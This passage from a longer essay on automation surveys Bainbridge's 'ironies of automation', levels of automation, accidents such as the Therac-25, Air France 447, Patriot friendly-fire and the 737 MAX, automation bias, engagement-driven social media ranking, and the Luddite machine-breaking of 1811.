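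Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too hot and each correction removes a fraction g of the error, so that

next error = (1 − g) × present error

A practised operator has a g close to 1 and gets the temperature right almost at once. A rusty one who overcorrects by half (g = 1.5) gets errors of −5, +2.5 and −1.25 degrees, so the temperature settles, but slowly. If his g is 2.2, the errors grow, to −12, +14.4 and −17.3. He also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. Bainbridge argued that because people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

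Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and people acquire it only by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is doing now, so manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act on very little information.

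Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth to argue that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That was too strong. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent later. This was a serious decline, but they still noticed most of the jumps. Bainbridge also argued, independently of these experiments, that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

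Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is too late. If a tank springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays steady. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, might need the greatest investment in training operators.

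Her remedies depended on the time available. If stopping is cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a fault causes damage within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower faults, operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Operators can't practise for a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

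The paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how often operators fail, but its predictions can be checked against accidents.

### Ten levels

Engineers already had a way to describe how much of a job they had given to the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. They are best known in roughly the form given in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

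| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
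| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If an operator is distracted one time in ten, a tenth of the correct actions fail to happen at level 5, while a tenth of the wrong ones go ahead at level 6.

A single scale is crude, and Parasuraman and his co-authors separated four functions that engineers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale also gives little guidance on moving between levels. In an experimental system at Sheridan's laboratory, an operator could program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and then take control by pulling on the stick. By then the arm had moved but the stick had not, so the designers had to add a special transition state to handle the mismatch in their positions.

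*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, describes an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked, they did best when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well, as Bainbridge would have expected.

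### Two deaths beside robots

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the automatic retrieval system was giving wrong counts. One of the system's one-ton vehicles struck him from behind and killed him. It kept working for about half an hour before colleagues found him. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million against the system's manufacturer, which they had accused of providing too few safeguards, such as a warning sound when the machine approached.

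A robot killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, on 4 July 1981. Opening the gate in the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but according to accounts of the accident, he went over the fence and accidentally started the robot. Its arm pinned him against another machine, and colleagues nearby did not know how to stop the robot.

Neither robot handed control back. Both could be stopped, but Williams was in no position to do it and Urada's colleagues did not understand how. Safety engineers settled on having workers cut the power and lock it off before going in, which needs no quick thinking. American rules have required this for most maintenance since 1989.

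### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or aim a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The strong beam would hit the patient almost directly if it came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with separate circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam unless the parts are in place. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these safeguards with software.

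Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It also showed a delivered dose of 6 units, instead of the 202 she had requested.

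The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as she normally did. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see the patient. He had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating another patient, who died within a month.

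Nobody could have interrupted the first dose, which took less than a second. The operator might have prevented the second, but the beam had swamped the detectors, so her screen showed too little radiation. She had been told in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators had also learned to press P to continue after the Therac-25's frequent alarms, up to 40 a day at one clinic, although Bainbridge had suggested that frequent alarms would at least keep operators in practice.

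The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The Therac-20's software had the same error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students started typing unusual sequences into the machine, but its separate circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

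AECL had repeatedly reassured hospitals. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Canadian regulators asked it to stop operators from continuing after a dose error, but it only reduced the number of retries from five to three. It did not agree until 1987 to add an independent hardware shutdown and to stop operators from using the P key after dose errors. The Food and Drug Administration approved the changes. One of its officials could not promise that the software was free of errors but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

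### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The times below come from the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects while the captain is resting; a co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
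| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns; the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The plane hits the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot flying the plane mostly kept the nose up, and within a minute of his taking over, the plane was outside the range in which it could fly normally. He also moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, much like Bainbridge's rusty operator. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in flying the plane manually at high altitude. An internal Air France study had already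 found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because it relied on readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, which the computers rejected when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When one co-pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose had caused it.

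The pilots had working controls throughout, but they did not understand the fault, and they lost control of the plane in the minute when they might have worked it out. The BEA rejected the assumption behind the procedures, that a surprised crew would first steady the plane and then diagnose the trouble. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, often without using the official procedure. So a crash was not inevitable after the handover, but safety depended on how two startled pilots reacted.

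### The Patriot batteries

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to approve each launch. Switching to automatic mode moves the system from level 5 to level 6, and it then fires unless somebody stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that his warning had no effect. The Army was pleased with the system after the 1991 Gulf War, and it then cut crews' training and experience.

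In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working alone because part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. The crew therefore had little to check the computer against, whereas the missile-warning officers of 1980 had been able to compare their screens with those at other command posts. US Central Command blamed a failure of the plane's identification transponder and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

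Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which seemed to give the decision to fire back to humans but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby was enough to make the system fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The missile hit an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

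An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Trusting it suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of its 11 engagements, about 18 per cent, were against its own side, even though the system must have classified friendly planes correctly a great many times.

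The same board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused any damage. Hawley accepted that people can't direct every shot against a mass missile attack, but he objected that the Army treated a person's presence as control. He wrote that a badly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". This is a problem for those, including campaigners against autonomous weapons, who have asked for a human in the loop. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's identifications, but it did not lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

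### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time the software pushed it down again. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

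On the Air France flight the automation left the pilots to fly the plane themselves, whereas on the Lion Air flight it kept counteracting them. Pilots could override the Lion Air system with a pair of switches that cut the power to the tail's electric motor, and a crew had done so on the same plane the day before the crash. But pilots had to recognise the problem first. Boeing had assumed they would respond in about four seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but at the speed they were flying they could not move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power MCAS pushed the nose down again.

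US regulators grounded the plane for about 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes with more force than a pilot can counteract. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator.

### Flying got much safer anyway

Flying has become much safer, though someone who read only accident reports might conclude that automation had made it more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a one in 350,000 risk of death per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and a one in 13.7 million risk between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell nearly fortyfold, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

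Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and crews' teamwork improved over the same decades. But some automation clearly helped. Airbus reports that planes whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have crashed through loss of control much less often than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in this finding because it makes such planes, but the pattern is plausible. The crash of Air France 447 fits it, because faulty speed readings had switched off the plane's protection against stalling.

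People can also cause a disaster by overriding a machine that is right. Over Überlingen in Germany on 1 July 2002, a collision-avoidance computer told a Russian crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose own computer had told its crew to descend. All 71 people on the two planes died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the computer. Designers have reversed the usual handover on American F-16 fighters. When a crash into the ground is about a second and a half away and the pilot has not reacted, the computer takes over and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least a dozen pilots, some of whom had blacked out.

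### What practice can repair

After Air France 447, regulators in Europe and the United States required airline pilots to train for full stalls and other upsets. Simulator studies suggest that how much such training helps depends on how airlines do it. Stephen Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that 747 pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in routine practice, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had practised varied and unpredictable scenarios handled a new surprise better than those who had practised predictable ones.

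Casner's group also tested which skills fade, and reported in 2014 that 16 airline pilots could still fly a simulated 747 by hand fairly well, though they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This partly corrects Bainbridge, who gave fading hand skills as much weight as fading knowledge. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to the remedies, and suggests that training, procedures and better design can also add to the problems they are supposed to solve.

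Automation bias has proved harder to reduce through training. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automatic aid responded to 97 per cent of the events, but students with one responded to only 59 per cent of those that the aid failed to flag. When the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, students followed them about two-thirds of the time.

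A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan put 44 doctors in the same position. All had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, and each diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although all were free to ignore the advice. They had more time than a Patriot crew and knew that such systems make mistakes.

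Two other recent studies looked at skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous fell from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it to 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a randomised experiment in January 2026 in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers still have to do when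 AI writes it.

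## Recommendation systems that optimise for attention

Social media feeds come from recommendation systems, programs that pick a few items for each person out of far more than anyone could look at. Billions of people now get some of their news, entertainment and political arguments this way. A doctor who gets bad advice from a program can still examine the patient, but someone scrolling through a feed has no such check, because the posts that the program left out never appear.

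Most of these systems use attention as a proxy objective. A company can't easily measure whether people feel informed or entertained, but it can count clicks and minutes. Wiener's warning about machines that do what they are told instead of what people want applies here, though engineers have plenty of time to step in. Any harm would build up over years, a little for each user, which makes it hard to prove.

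### How a program ranks a feed

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar people liked. In 2023 Twitter, now X, narrowed hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or keep watching it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

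score = (weight × chance of a like) + (weight × chance of a reply) + ...

The recommendation system shows the highest-scoring posts first, after some adjustments, such as spreading out posts by the same author. It then records what the user does and uses those records to train the model that makes the next predictions.

Samuel's checkers program chose its moves with a similar sum but adjusted the weights itself, whereas a company's staff usually choose the weights for a feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) count ten kinds of engagement that Twitter's system predicted in April 2023, when the company published its weights. The table applies four of those weights to two posts, using invented probabilities of engagement.

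| Predicted action | Weight | Chance, calm post | Points | Chance, angry post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 0.027 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Report to moderators | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Score | | | 0.062 | | 0.118 |

The angry post gets a third as many likes but nearly twice the score, because one reply counts as much as 27 likes and many people reply when they are annoyed.

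### Ten clicks against twelve

Suppose that a recommendation system counts only clicks, and that 10 per cent of the people who see a calm post click on it, compared with 12 per cent for an angry one. On Monday the system divides 2,000 places equally between the two kinds and gets 100 clicks from the calm posts and 120 from the angry ones. On Tuesday it gives all 2,000 places to angry posts and gets 240 clicks. Clicks have risen by 9 per cent and calm posts have disappeared from the feed, even though 88 per cent of the people who see an angry post don't click on it.

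Tuesday's records contain 2,000 observations of angry posts and none of calm ones. If people tire of anger and would now click on 15 per cent of calm posts, the system can't detect the change, because its latest figure for calm posts is Monday's 10 per cent. Chance can also distort its figures. If the system had shown each kind only 100 times, calm posts would have got more clicks nearly three times in ten, and it might have filled the feed with those instead.

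Engineers know this problem well and can remedy it by filling some places in the feed at random. If the system does this with one place in 20, it shows about 50 calm posts a day and loses one click. Real systems also make separate predictions for each user and limit repetition, so their feeds rarely end up with only one kind of post.

Filling some places in a feed at random doesn't stop writers from adapting to what spreads. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that writers learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone has available to read. Once calm writers have quit or become strident, there are fewer calm posts to pick at random.

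### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program. It released 100 million ratings that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,000 films, and held back 3 million for contestants to predict. The measure of error was

error = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

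*The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) describes how a leading team predicted viewers' ratings of films. One method used the viewer's own ratings of similar films. Another scored every film and every viewer on 20 to 40 factors. If a film scores 0.9 for comedy and −0.2 for romance, and a viewer's taste for them is 0.8 and 0.5, the match is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62, and the program predicts a higher rating than usual. But the program worked out the factors from the ratings, without naming them, and some may mean nothing to a person.

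The team's entry in October 2007 blended 107 sets of predictions and was 8.43 per cent better than Netflix's program. By July 2009 the team had joined with other teams, and together they won the prize with an improvement of 10.06 per cent, which cut the error from about 0.95 of a star to 0.86. Their winning entry blended more than 800 models, and Chris Volinsky of the team told Eurozine's essayist that nobody could fully understand it.

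Netflix never used that blend, the most famous incomprehensible recommender of its time. According to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, the company took two methods from the 2007 entry, which together gave roughly nine-tenths of that entry's improvement, and decided that the later gains didn't justify the engineering work. The contest rewarded every hundredth of a per cent, so contestants had a reason to keep adding models, but a business did not.

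Netflix's goal had also changed. DVD customers queued films for the following week and rated them afterwards, while streaming customers chose something for that evening, and Netflix could see whether they finished it. People may order a serious film for later and watch a light one tonight, so ratings and viewing records can lead to different recommendations. Recommenders can also change the tastes they predict. The Eurozine essay gives the example of a listener who comes to like a kind of music because the streaming service Spotify keeps playing it.

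### Bubbles, watch time and a week of altered moods

The best-known name for this worry comes from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He had noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He feared that personalised feeds and search results would confine each person to their own set of agreeable information, with limits that nobody had chosen or could see.

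His evidence was mostly anecdotal. In 2015 Facebook researchers published figures for 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. Facebook's ranking reduced the news that people saw from the other political side by about 5 per cent for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals. Users' choice of friends mattered more than the ranking. Facebook had an interest in that result, but outside studies of Google's search engine also found little sign of filter bubbles.

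YouTube's engineers had meanwhile found that clicks were a bad target, because they rewarded misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 they switched to watch time. If a video with a lurid picture gets 12 clicks per 100 showings and people leave after half a minute, it earns 6 minutes of watch time. A duller video that gets 8 clicks and holds people for five minutes earns 40 minutes, so it ranks higher despite getting fewer clicks. This dealt with the misleading titles and pictures, but people can also spend hours on something they later wish they had not watched.

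Guillaume Chaslot, a French engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations and left in 2013, became the best-known critic of the company's focus on watch time. He argued that YouTube put it ahead of truth and balance, and he wrote a program that started from a search and kept following the recommendations. The Guardian sorted 1,000 of the videos the program encountered most often before the 2016 US presidential election, and judged that 551 favoured Donald Trump and 92 favoured Hillary Clinton. YouTube rejected the method. Because the program had no viewing history and followed every suggestion, it recorded what YouTube recommended to a new viewer, not what people chose to watch.

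The episode that angered people most took place at Facebook, whose users had protested against its News Feed when it appeared in 2006. For one week in January 2012, a company researcher and two academics altered the feeds of 689,003 users without asking them. The system withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and the researchers counted the emotional words in what these people then wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. When the results came out in June 2014, people objected mainly to the lack of consent, and the journal's editors published a statement of concern.

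The effect was real but tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood, since "not happy" contains a happy word. The researchers had already argued that, across all of Facebook, even such a small shift would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

These worries underlie three complaints: that companies do not understand their systems, that feeds change what people believe, and that companies could change their feeds but choose not to. The first and third are in tension, because a company that could fix its feed still controls it.

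### Whether companies understand their systems

Nobody at a large platform can explain every step that led a user to see a particular post, because the predictions come from models with an enormous number of automatically adjusted settings. But staff chose the weights given to these predictions, and there are few of them. Companies also constantly test changes on random samples of users, so they can see a new weight's average effect on whatever they measure. In Rosenberg's terms, the system is opaque for explaining a single choice but fairly clear for raising the number of comments.

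In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reactions when ranking posts, saying that it wanted more conversation between friends. In documents leaked in 2021, its own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Staff of one Polish political party had told Facebook that their posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative as a result.

Facebook did not foresee this effect but later discovered it. It would have struggled to learn this from an ordinary test, because political parties do not rewrite their posts for a ranking that only one user in a hundred sees. Companies therefore understand their systems better than the complaint implies, except for the slow effects on what people write, which may matter most.

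### Whether feeds change what people believe

A vivid version of this fear was YouTube's "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is slightly more extreme than the last. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few watched far-right videos, and many of those who did reached the videos from other websites. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans saw on YouTube in 2020. Viewers of extremist channels tended to have high levels of racial and gender resentment already, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to other people.

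Chen's study can't show that Chaslot was wrong about earlier years, because in January 2019 YouTube had begun to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts to imitate viewers and got a less reassuring result. The recommendations matched each account's politics, and accounts with a very right-wing history were shown a growing but still limited share of videos from extremist or conspiratorial channels. In 2025 researchers reported experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube with slanted or balanced recommendations. Slanted recommendations affected what people watched but hardly changed their opinions, at least in the short term. YouTube seems to have offered extreme videos mostly to people who were already looking for them.

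The largest tests of how feeds affect political belief took place around the American election of 2020, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but more political posts and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In another experiment, Facebook showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that this did not reduce polarised attitudes as predicted.

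Meta's executives took the results, published in July 2023, as support for their view that the platforms were not a main cause of political hostility. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff controlled the data and knew what the academics could ask for. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had taken dozens of emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and that views of untrustworthy news had fallen by about a quarter. The two groups were still comparable, but the 2023 research had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy news than usual.

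Another objection is that turning off a feed's algorithm does not fully remove its influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a chronological feed still carries posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm may also have suggested many of the accounts a user follows.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this second effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithm showed more conservative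 posts than the chronological feed and less than half as many posts from news organisations. It did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

Turning the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were already using it. People who had switched to the algorithm had started to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their chronological feeds if they switched back. That could explain why the 2020 experiments, which only turned the algorithm off, found no such effect. But the 24 per cent of users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that no survey recorded, and the results depend on X's algorithm and owner at that time.

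In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 users of Twitter (now X) about the first ten posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts normally vary), and made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

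Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts alter feelings by rearranging the feeds of 1,256 X users, whom they recruited before the 2024 election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week the extension moved those posts down for some people and added more for others. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025.

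People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5. The researchers equate this with the rise in American hostility over about three years, but that comparison overstates the effect, because nobody knows whether a change after one week lasts. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but those changes had gone by the final survey.

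The longest test so far had similar results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from reliable outlets. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

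Feeds can therefore change political feelings and some opinions, but by a few points on a long scale. These experiments do not support the idea that an algorithm can turn an ordinary user into an extremist. But they compare people who read from the same pool of posts, so they can't measure how ranking has changed that pool.

### Whether companies could change their feeds

Companies can change their feeds and have done so. YouTube said that its 2019 changes cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos through recommendations by 70 per cent. Facebook had given an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like. When it cut that weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before, according to documents reported in 2021. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, quotes X's former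 head of product as saying that the company knew angry replies were boosting posts designed to enrage people, and that it had changed a weight.

The usual explanation for why platforms have not gone further is that they sell advertisements against the time people spend. The recent experiments suggest that they may lose little of that time. In Piccardi's experiment, moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on time spent or on likes and reposts. Under the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. These figures cover only desktop computers, though, and a loss of 22 seconds a day would matter to a platform with billions of users.

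It is harder to say what a company should change its feed to. A chronological feed showed Facebook users more untrustworthy news. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of posts people said they wanted, and it contained less anger, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side. That would create the bubble that Pariser feared. X's actual feed has the opposite problem, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and found that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values, because people engage more with what they disagree with.

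Users also disagree about how feeds should be ranked. In a poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 per cent to 38. A company that follows its most active customers will keep ranking by engagement, despite the overall preference for chronological feeds.

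Companies can change their feeds and often have, so the complaint that they refuse to is only partly right. But they decide which changes to keep, and outsiders can seldom check their reasons. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that testing a platform's features usually requires its cooperation, which is rare. Martin Saveski, who worked on the experiment with hostile posts, told Scientific American that browser extensions give independent researchers some of the power that only the platforms had. But an extension can't change what people write. Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall more than it did in their experiment if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to post differently.

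## How people protested, and what the protests changed

Only a company can change its feed for everyone, so users who want it changed have to put pressure on the company. Protesters try to make whoever controls a system use that control differently. Since 1811 people have smashed machines, refused to build them, occupied computer rooms, gone to court and taken their business elsewhere. Most objected to what the owners were doing with the machines. The main exceptions were computer professionals, some of whom doubted that anyone could control the systems their governments wanted.

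### Broken frames and burnt computers

In February 1811 stocking-makers around Nottingham broke into workshops and removed the jack wires from wide knitting frames, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a peaceful meeting in the town, knitters attacked a workshop in the village of Arnold and smashed the frames. According to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004), this was the first attack on frames in the name of Ludd, the movement's imaginary leader.

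The wide frames turned out large pieces of cheap cloth that workers cut and sewed into stockings, whereas a skilled knitter made each stocking in one piece. The knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The frames were not a new invention, and Klein quotes Binfield as saying that the Luddites opposed the use of existing machines "in ways that reduced wages and produced shoddy clothing".

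That reading fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire. The Yorkshire croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and the new shearing frames needed far less skill to do the same job. The croppers do seem to have wanted to get rid of those machines. In 1809 Parliament repealed an old law that banned a related machine, the gig mill.

Machines were also easy to reach. Strikes were hard to organise across scattered workshops, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The Luddites also sent petitions and wrote to officials and industrialists, as The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes. In December 1811, knitters and employers negotiated partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but the talks failed to restore earlier rates of pay. The proclamation, dated 23 December, threatened informers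 with death.

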